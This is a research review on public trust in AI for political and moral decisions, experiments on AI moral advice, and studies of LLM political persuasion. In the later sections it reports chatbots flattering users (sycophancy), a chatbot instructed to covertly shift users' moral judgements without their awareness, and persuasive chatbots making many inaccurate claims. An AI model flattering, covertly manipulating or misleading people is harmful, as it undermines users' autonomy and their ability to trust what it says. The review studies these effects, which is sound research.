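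That figure probably does not come from a direct comparison. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% of the 1,052 people in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials. On those figures, the share who trusted their chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30% (if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot) to 58% (if nobody trusted both). Reports also differ on how many people trust chatbots. The 2025 summary also gives 55%, and another post by the Collective Intelligence Project gives 50%.

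The ranking varies less than the percentages. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on four rounds, people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Trust in the companies that make chatbots was much lower, at about 34%. Users seem to judge a chatbot by their own experience of it, even though its maker decides how it behaves.

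In successive rounds of a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, around 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. But when the project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round how they would most like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues so that they can decide.

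The two results are compatible because the 37% were comparing AI with politicians, whereas the later question also let people keep the decision themselves. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so most people who turned down the AI didn't want to hand over the decision at all. Of the few who would hand it over, about three in ten chose the AI.

Participants made similar distinctions on other questions. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10% would let one attend a meeting in their place. If an AI identified common ground among citizens, 13.5% would base new policy or rules on it. In an earlier round, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People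 Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that the project describes trust as high when AI advises or informs and lower when it acts autonomously. The size of the drop is uncertain because the questions about advice and autonomy differ in more than the AI's role: trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests is different from wanting it to run a community's affairs.

The project also warns that its survey is not a nationally representative poll. It recruits through Prolific, and two thirds of the participants in the ninth round were under 35. Most lived in urban areas and spent a lot of time online. Since young people use chatbots more, the levels of trust are probably higher than among the general public, which makes the 3.7% more striking.

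People can keep the decision and still defer to AI. A citizen might ask a chatbot to explain a proposed property tax, find that the explanation leans towards the tax, and vote for it on that basis. Demand for this kind of help is high. In the ninth round, participants said what help they wanted with several kinds of community decision, and for each kind more chose AI than human help. CleanTechnica reports that, for a decision affecting daily life, almost 40% thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly, while about 31% thought a person would.

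### Who makes the decision

Survey respondents have to imagine arrangements that most have never thought about. An experiment can hold the decision fixed and change only who makes it. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) did this with the European Union's annual budget and measured perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision or decision-maker as rightful.

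In an April 2019 experiment, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read a short text about the EU budget and saw a pie chart of how the money would be spent. Everyone saw the same chart, but the text had three versions. One described EU politicians making the decision, as they do now. In another, an AI system made it alone, and in the third, an AI system made suggestions and the politicians then passed them. Participants rated whether citizens like them had a say, whether the process was fair and appropriate, whether it would achieve goals such as better environmental protection, and whether they accepted the budget.

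The table gives the difference from politicians deciding alone. Participants answered on five-point scales.

| | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| It will achieve its goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| I accept the budget | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

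People accepted the same budget less readily when an AI had drawn it up alone than when politicians had. When an AI gave advice but politicians made the final decision, acceptance was almost identical to that for politicians alone. AI advice lowered ratings on only one measure, whether citizens had a say. Participants gave the existing process just 1.9 out of 5 on that measure, so they already felt they had very little influence, and they thought AI would reduce it further.

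Starke and Lünich had expected AI to do better than politicians at achieving the goals, but it did worse. The effects were moderate. The largest, on having a say, was about half a standard deviation, and the others for AI deciding alone were between 0.2 and 0.3. That range is close to the average aversion to highly autonomous AI in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, which mostly covered settings unrelated to government.

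Participants in the experiment who read about politicians were judging an existing system, while the others were told that the AI arrangement was only a possibility. Some of the drop may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, and if so it could shrink as people get used to AI. The panel was also well educated and made up of volunteers, and it took part more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. That is far above the 3.7% in the Global Dialogues, but support for rule by AI depends a good deal on the other options offered, and the European question did not include deciding for oneself with an AI's help.

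### Accepting a decision one opposed

The legitimacy of a decision matters most to the people who opposed it. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as fair "losers' consent". Democracies depend on it after every election, and a government that made decisions with AI would need it too.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI could help produce it. They asked 181 Americans, rather than an AI, to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. About half had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, used a display that placed other interviewees along a line by how strongly an LLM predicted they would support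 the proposal. Users could open people's profiles and hear them describe their experiences.

Everyone then learned that the vote had gone against them. Those who had used the display trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and better understood how it was reached (0.77). They also seemed more willing to abide by it (0.34), though that result is less certain. Their opinions on the proposals did not measurably change.

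The AI interview had less effect. It made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but did not reliably increase their trust in the decision. It also seemed to weaken the display's effect on trust, which was a gain of 0.71 for people who had not given an interview and about 0.18 for those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, a government that invites citizens to give their views to an AI and then overrules them could gain less goodwill than it hoped.

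The comparison group saw only the result, not why others had voted as they did. Almost any explanation might have improved on that, including a page of written comments with no AI involved. The researchers also set the results themselves, choosing which profiles each person saw so that average support matched the announced outcome. The display therefore raised trust in a majority that they had constructed. People can sincerely accept a decision based on a false idea of how it was made, which is one reason philosophers distinguish perceived legitimacy from a justified claim to be accepted.

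### Whether acceptance falls on value-laden decisions

The EU budget experiment cannot show whether people object more to AI when a decision depends on values, because it included no technical decision for comparison. Its only decision was how to divide money between farming, research and the environment, which is clearly a matter of values.

The ninth Global Dialogue asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. People were more relaxed about AI applying existing rules, which usually involves fewer value judgements than writing them. If the AI gave a quick answer, 33% would prefer that to a longer meeting in person.

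Anyone worried only about competence should have no objection to an AI that is assumed to be accurate, so most participants must have had some other objection. One explanation, which at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with, was that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected". This objection is about who is entitled to decide, so better models would not resolve it.

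These cases also involve high stakes, and people may be reacting to those. A prison sentence is severe and hard to undo, and a mistake in a law affects everyone. An experiment could separate the effect of stakes from that of value judgements by describing two versions of a flood-defence scheme with the same number of homes at risk. The AI would calculate how high a barrier must be to protect a town in one version, and decide which of two equally large neighbourhoods goes without a barrier in the other. If people were less willing to accept the AI's choice between neighbourhoods, the value judgement would be the likelier cause.

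No similar drop appears when AI only assists. Spending priorities are among the most contested issues in local politics, yet for decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% in the ninth round wanted help from AI and 28.0% wanted help from a person. That gap is wider than for local services (46.7% and 35.8%). In Enock and Margetts' survey, trust in LLMs on elections was only four to eight points below trust on law, health, climate change and public services. Trust was much lower on personal relationships, where people may want advice from someone who knows them.

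## Do people follow AI advice on moral questions?

Experiments with moral dilemmas are the closest researchers have come to testing AI advice on the value judgements in a policy question. Someone torn between keeping a promise and making more money usually knows what will happen either way and has to decide which matters more. In these experiments, what people say about an adviser often doesn't match how its advice affects their judgement.

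### Stated distrust of AI moral advisers

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) compared trust in human and AI moral advisers across four studies with 2,604 participants. In one study, 1,008 UK adults considered life-and-death dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. Participants gave their own view, then read a recommendation with a one-sentence justification, worded the same whether it came from a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less than the human expert, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice.

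Trust also depended on the content of the advice. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, even if that means harming someone. Deontological advice appeals to duties and rights, such as the duty not to kill. Participants had less trust in both human and AI advisers who gave the utilitarian advice to kill one person as a means of saving others. This remained true after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Agreement predicted trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human or AI. People who agreed with an AI were also less confident that they would agree with it again than people who agreed with a human, perhaps because they thought the AI had been right by luck.

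Some of this distrust fades when people read what an AI has written. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people real dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Those who saw only the dilemmas wanted advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Others read answers from GPT-4 and the columnist side by side, and preferred GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases when the answers were labelled and 53.7% when they were not. The rise from 27.4% is partly because the first group chose whose advice they would want, while the others chose the more useful answer. The seven-point gap between labelled and unlabelled answers is a cleaner measure of the remaining distrust.

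*In God We Trust, in AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) found that, in a US sample of 695, people who were more religious were more open to seeking moral advice from AI, apparently because they tend to seek moral guidance from many sources.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries that, unlike these experiments, measured whether advice changed people's minds. Here too, participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but they still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on moral rules or duties).

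### The same advice from a philosopher, an AI or a bad chatbot

Landes and colleagues studied more ordinary choices. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. They gave 189 UK adults six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written for either the selfish or the altruistic option. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from "Frederick Shields", who had a PhD in philosophy. Everyone then marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale.

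Participants who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read the altruistic advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or an AI made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for the AI's). But the sample of 189 was too small to show that the two had equal influence. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −13 to 9 points for the difference in their influence, so one could have been far more influential than the other.

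A larger experiment gives a better estimate. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, an earlier version of *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether, in the footbridge dilemma, it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, credited to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". The table shows how many then thought it right to push.

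| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 pp |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 pp |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 pp |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 pp |

The advice had a very large effect whether it was attributed to a moral adviser or to ChatGPT, with no significant difference between the two. Averaging the rows gives a difference of 58 points for the moral adviser and about 49 for ChatGPT, so the chatbot label may still have reduced the advice's influence somewhat. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advisers across four studies.

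People may not notice such influence. In an earlier footbridge experiment by Krügel's team, 80% of participants said the advice had not affected their answers, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* Many of them could have been right. Of those whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger, 63% approved of doing so, compared with 25% of those it advised against it. Each person read only one piece of advice, so the 38-point gap could arise if an average of just 19% of readers across the two groups changed their answer.

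People can learn little about an adviser's quality from a label, so Landes and colleagues also had 490 people try out "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful advice or useless advice that looked useful. When a participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice 38.0 and the useless version's −33.4. Both versions then gave the same prewritten advice on a dilemma that participants had already answered once.

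People's answers differed by about 24 points between selfish and altruistic advice when it came from the useful version of the chatbot, and by 29 when it came from the useless one. The difference could be chance, but the 95% interval is consistent with a bad record reducing the advice's influence by at most about a fifth. However, people seem to have revised their opinion of the bad chatbot once it said something sensible, and by the end they rated its advice 0.6, close to the middle of the scale.

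### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In a further study with 663 people, Landes and colleagues gave AdviceAI a good track record in every case and varied the reasons it gave. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another group read a restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons. The rest read absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

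People who read no reasons moved 6.9 points towards the advice, and people who read absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it. Good reasons did not work significantly better than none. The researchers report that people who read good reasons or none moved 8.4 points on average, which puts the group with good reasons at about 10. Good reasons may therefore have helped by an amount too small for the study to detect. Participants who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer.

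In the footbridge table, too, arguments did not make the moral adviser more influential, and ChatGPT's advice had, if anything, more effect without them.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 165 people in Russia. Participants answered 18 dilemmas aloud after hearing what they believed was an AI, though it was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the voice gave an answer that went against prevailing moral norms. Participants conformed much more when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification (d = 0.80). With that justification, they conformed about as much as other participants did to six actors who gave the same answers on a video call.

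One possible explanation is that people will follow unexplained advice if it seems acceptable, but an AI that keeps giving strange advice has to give reasons to persuade them. The footbridge results do not fit this, because most people ordinarily think it wrong to push the stranger, yet unexplained advice to push him was very effective. Venerina and colleagues also had only about 40 people in each group, so their estimate is much less certain than the footbridge figures.

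### Whether people were deferring

AdviceAI's recommendation shifted participants' views nearly as much without reasons as with good ones, so Landes and colleagues conclude that participants were deferring to AdviceAI rather than weighing its reasons.

The findings on source and track record make it harder to accept that people were deferring to the AI. People usually defer to someone because they think that person knows better, so they should defer less to an AI that they rate as less reliable than a philosopher, and much less to one that has just prescribed interpretive dance. There was little sign of either difference.

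Landes and colleagues reply that people judge each piece of advice separately and follow it unless something is obviously wrong with it. They describe this as deferring "but not blindly". This low standard was enough for people to reject an argument about sentient laptops, but the study did not test whether they would reject a fluent argument with a subtle flaw. People also kept much of their own view. In the groups that read good reasons or no reasons, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 to 50, which was still on the altruistic side.

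An unexplained recommendation could change people's answers for reasons other than deference. Everyone knows why a person might want an extra $100, so advice to sell the laptop online could prompt people to think of the reasons themselves, which Howell would not count as deference. People may also have felt freer to give an answer they were already tempted to give, or the advice may have worked as an anchor. A study could test this by including a group that received the same recommendation from a coin toss. If that group's answers also moved by 7 points, deference would explain none of the shift.

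Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, accept any advice that offers a way out, and justify their choice afterwards. Their evidence comes from people who followed advice that included an argument. On scales from 0 to 6, those advised by ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral adviser's (2.79 against 3.19), but rated the identical advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues infer that people who could not appeal to the chatbot's authority persuaded themselves that its advice was good.

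That inference is weak because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. Some people may follow advice because they respect the adviser, and others because the advice seems plausible. A source with little authority would attract few followers of the first kind, so its followers would rate its advice as more plausible on average, even without any self-deception. The better evidence for Krügel's view is that arguments made the advice seem more plausible but no more influential.

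Landes and colleagues suspect that changes like these fade quickly, since people have not thought much about the issue itself. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports longer-lasting effects from conversation. Its 53 participants discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and four with one that was not. Only the first chatbot changed their judgements, making some stricter and others more lenient. The effect was larger two weeks later (d between 1.04 and 2.07) than immediately afterwards (0.74 to 1.58), and participants remained unaware of the chatbot's aim. These effects are remarkably large, and the sample was small. Participants may also have adopted the chatbot's arguments as their own during the conversations, so the results may not show how long the effect of a bare recommendation lasts.

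### A trusted adviser that did not change donations

In these experiments, people often moved towards the advice of an AI that they trusted less than a person. The donation experiment in Maier and colleagues' *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* had nearly the reverse result. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The rest decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after chatting with an LLM, chatting with another participant or receiving no advice.

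People rated the LLM as far more trustworthy than the human adviser (d = 0.92), but they gave an average of £25.8 after talking to it, compared with £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences in giving was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference between the LLM and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment does not rule out a sizeable fall in giving.

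The high trust in the LLM is less surprising given that the human advisers here were strangers who wrote 65 words on average, compared with the LLM's 525. Myers and Everett's participants instead compared an AI with an expert who had extensive training. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI varies between systems, people and contexts.

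Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, probably explains part of the missing effect. The LLM affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged one. An adviser who endorses someone's plan gives them no different view to defer to. The weight of advice is then undefined, because the advice equals the first answer and the formula's denominator is zero.

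Agreement also seems to increase trust. The more sycophantic people found an adviser, whether human or AI, the less manipulative they thought it was. Myers and Everett also found that people trust advisers they agree with. Together, these findings suggest that trust ratings partly measure how well an adviser's views match the user's own. Trust based on agreement is a poor guide to whether people would accept the adviser's conclusion when it differs from their own.

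The LLM and human advisers also suggested similar donations, averaging £36.7 and £35.9 respectively when they named a sum. Participants who followed the advice exactly would therefore have given about the same in either group. The model gave everything away when it made the decision itself, but it adapted to the user in conversation. Maier and colleagues therefore could not test whether people would side with an LLM over a person when the two disagreed.

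The donation result is compatible with the dilemma results, where the researchers made the AI take a side. An LLM's influence on a moral choice may depend less on how much people trust it than on whether it recommends something they were not already going to do. Wolff found that people changed their decisions much more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and were more likely to change them when they found the advice helpful.

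### Choosing an adviser for its verdict or its reasons

Outside experiments, people choose which adviser to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied this choice with 121 people in the US and the UK. They measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and gave each one three chatbots to compare. Suppose a woman values caring for others more than achievement, and has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The chatbots would advise her as follows:

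- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Across eight dilemmas, participants most often wanted to consult the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It received 40% of choices. The chatbot that shared their values and gave the expected recommendation received 31%, and the one that gave the expected recommendation but did not share their values received 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative argued in terms they accept.

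The preference is weaker than these figures make it look. Two of the three chatbots recommended the verdict the participant was expected to favour, so they split the choices of anyone who wanted it. Together they received 60% of choices, while the two that argued from the participant's own values received 71%. Random choice would have given each pair 67%, so people leaned only slightly towards shared values and slightly away from the expected verdict. The researchers also inferred that verdict from the questionnaire, and participants may not have agreed with it.

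People were more likely to reject all three chatbots when a chatbot would have a larger role. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. People who clearly ranked one of the competing values above the other were also more likely to refuse. In the third of participants with the clearest priorities, 17% refused to consult a chatbot and 41% refused to let one draft a message, compared with 5% and 16% in the third with the least clear priorities.

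### From private dilemmas to public policy

Deciding whether to sell a laptop to an uncle and deciding how to vote on a tax can both require people to weigh their own interests against someone else's, and no expert can prove whose should come first. If people accept a chatbot's advice about the laptop after a quick look, they might do the same with its advice on a ballot measure they have never thought about.

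But the AdviceAI test was unusually favourable to the AI. Landes and colleagues deliberately chose difficult dilemmas, and they tested AdviceAI only on two where the AI's advice had already worked in their study with the philosopher. Many people have held opinions on immigration or abortion for years and do not find these issues difficult. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow moral advice to escape a hard choice. If so, people who find an issue easy have little reason to follow advice on it.

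Party loyalty also gives people another source to defer to. Parties don't take positions on questions like the uncle's laptop, but a voter whose chatbot recommends a carbon tax may already know that her party opposes one. She may wonder whether the chatbot is politically biased, which participants in these experiments had no reason to do. If people reject advice only when something looks obviously wrong with it, partisans may reject much more of it, because they can take a recommendation that favours the other side as a sign that something is wrong.

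Policies also create winners and losers. A homeowner who supports new flats on her street accepts drawbacks for her neighbours as well as herself, and they may resent her for it. An AI that recommends the flats because many more people would benefit gives roughly the kind of utilitarian advice that people trusted less in Myers and Everett's experiments. The dilemmas in those experiments involved killing someone, though, and people may object much less to a utilitarian case for housing.

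People could be more willing to defer to AI on policy than on personal moral questions, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election and a voter therefore risks little by taking a chatbot's advice. Someone who breaks a promise on a chatbot's advice still has to face the person they made it to. The experiments on moral advice are probably most informative about policy questions on which parties have taken no clear side, such as how a town should allocate places at a popular school, and about people who have no strong values at stake in the answer.

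## How far can a conversation with an AI change political opinions?

Experiments on political persuasion, unlike the studies of moral dilemmas, deal with policy proposals, ballot measures and presidential candidates, on which people have both party loyalties and facts to draw on. In the largest of these experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes moved average opinion on a policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Americans' views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved less. In a later set of policy experiments, most of the change had disappeared when researchers followed up with participants five to ten months afterwards.

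### How the experiments measure persuasion

Most of these experiments use the before-and-after agreement scale and add a randomly chosen control group, which has no persuasive conversation or talks to an AI about something unrelated. Researchers compare the two groups because answers can change without any persuasion. If agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talk to the persuasive LLM and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 10 points.

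Random assignment shows that the conversation caused the difference, but not which part of it did. To find that out, researchers also vary the model, its training or its instructions.

### The largest experiments on policy opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants had to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across the conditions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position.

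Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinions more than the message did, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. This implies that reading moved people about 7 points and talking about 10, so most of the effect did not depend on dialogue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A 3-point gap is hard to detect without a very large sample, which may explain the disagreement.

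Bigger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers trained a model after its initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released months apart, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade the user most, and had the chatbot send that reply. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

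Personalisation had a much smaller effect. Giving the model information about the user, such as their starting opinion, age or party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will sway voters mainly by tailoring arguments to their profiles. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year, which would have far more information about them than a survey collects.

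### Candidates in three national elections

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, review experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, that focused on candidates rather than policies. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 people in the United States talked to an LLM that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

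The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, or 1.5 points, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly, and many of them were already near the top of the scale. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the US shift was "not a huge effect", though it was larger than campaign advertisements usually achieve.

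The effects were much larger elsewhere. Chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in the weeks before their 2025 elections. They also raised sceptics' support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs by nearly 15 points (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*).

The Massachusetts result fits the expectation that AI influences people most where parties have taken no clear side. The Canadian and Polish results fit that expectation less well, because those elections were contests between parties. How much voters already know may matter as much as partisanship. Trump was running for president for the third time, so Americans had probably already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about him.

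### Chatbots against debaters, canvassers and campaign advertisements

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best performer won £1,000. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

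| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by about a point, which could be due to chance. The table understates how much the gap narrowed, because its first four rows use the AI's average across several experiments. The debaters were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI in the same experiment before coaching, and 4.1 points less persuasive after.

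Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. These figures include people who moved only from mild opposition to mild support, so those who switched may not have changed their minds by much.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. With similar limits on length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world (the 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to 1.6 points).

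The format of the contest favored the AI. Everyone communicated by text, although canvassers normally meet people face to face, and humans could not paste in prepared answers. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a local doctor might do better than any of them.

Campaign advertisements provide another benchmark. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that conversations with two earlier Claude models were about as persuasive as videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models with 19,145 participants. In one comparison, the share who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation and by 13.5 after a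 campaign video. But the conversations also took more time. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation included over 600 words from the chatbot.

Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. The ranking was similar on immigration and the minimum wage, so some models may be more persuasive whatever the subject.

### Petitions and donations

People can change a survey answer without being willing to act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

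The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise because they rest on so few points, with approximate 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79. The results show that a strategy's effect on opinion is an unreliable guide to its effect on action, but the two could still be related. Because the results compare strategies rather than individuals, they don't show whether a person whose opinion changes becomes more likely to sign.

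The two effects seem to come from different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had already supported it. Someone who signs a petition she already agreed with is acting on her own view at the chatbot's prompting, not deferring to it about the policy.

This also helps explain why facts about the issue worked better on opinions than on actions. Of the eight strategies, the one built on such facts was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others.

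The professional canvassers also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had worked for seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. The LLM in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, which was not instructed to persuade, did not increase giving. The two experiments also differed in the sums and charities involved, but an LLM's instructions may determine whether it influences people at all.

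### Many claims and little time to check them

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. The most effective strategy, providing as many facts and as much evidence as possible, moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

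The contest with human experts produced a similar pattern. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Over 14 minutes, the median conversation length in those experiments, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. Few people could look up a claim about housing costs or hospital waiting times that quickly, let alone while writing a reply.

To test the role of facts, Lin and colleagues barred the chatbot from using them. Its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, as Science in Poland reports.

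Claims did not have to be true to persuade. In the 2025 experiments on policy, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but the share fell when researchers pushed the AI to be more persuasive. Claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to concentrate on facts and 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates.

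False claims do not seem to be why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The false claims more likely arose because a model told to produce many claims runs short of good ones. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

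Chen, Kalla and Le found evidence that using more facts does not always make a chatbot more persuasive. An instruction to concentrate on facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Conversations with more named sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others. Suggestions that the user take some action had the strongest link with opinion change, though chatbots may have made them mostly to users who were already starting to agree.

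Slowing the AI down also changed more than the number of claims. It gave people more time to think of objections, and shorter messages leave less room to explain anything. Facts clearly matter, since barring them removed much of the effect, but how much adding more of them increases persuasion appears to depend on the model.

### Reasons, or deference on the facts?

In Canada and Poland, taking away the chatbot's evidence removed most of its effect on people's opinions. This may mean that people were responding to reasons. If they were simply adopting the chatbot's verdict, taking away the evidence should have made little difference, as was the case in the experiments on moral dilemmas.

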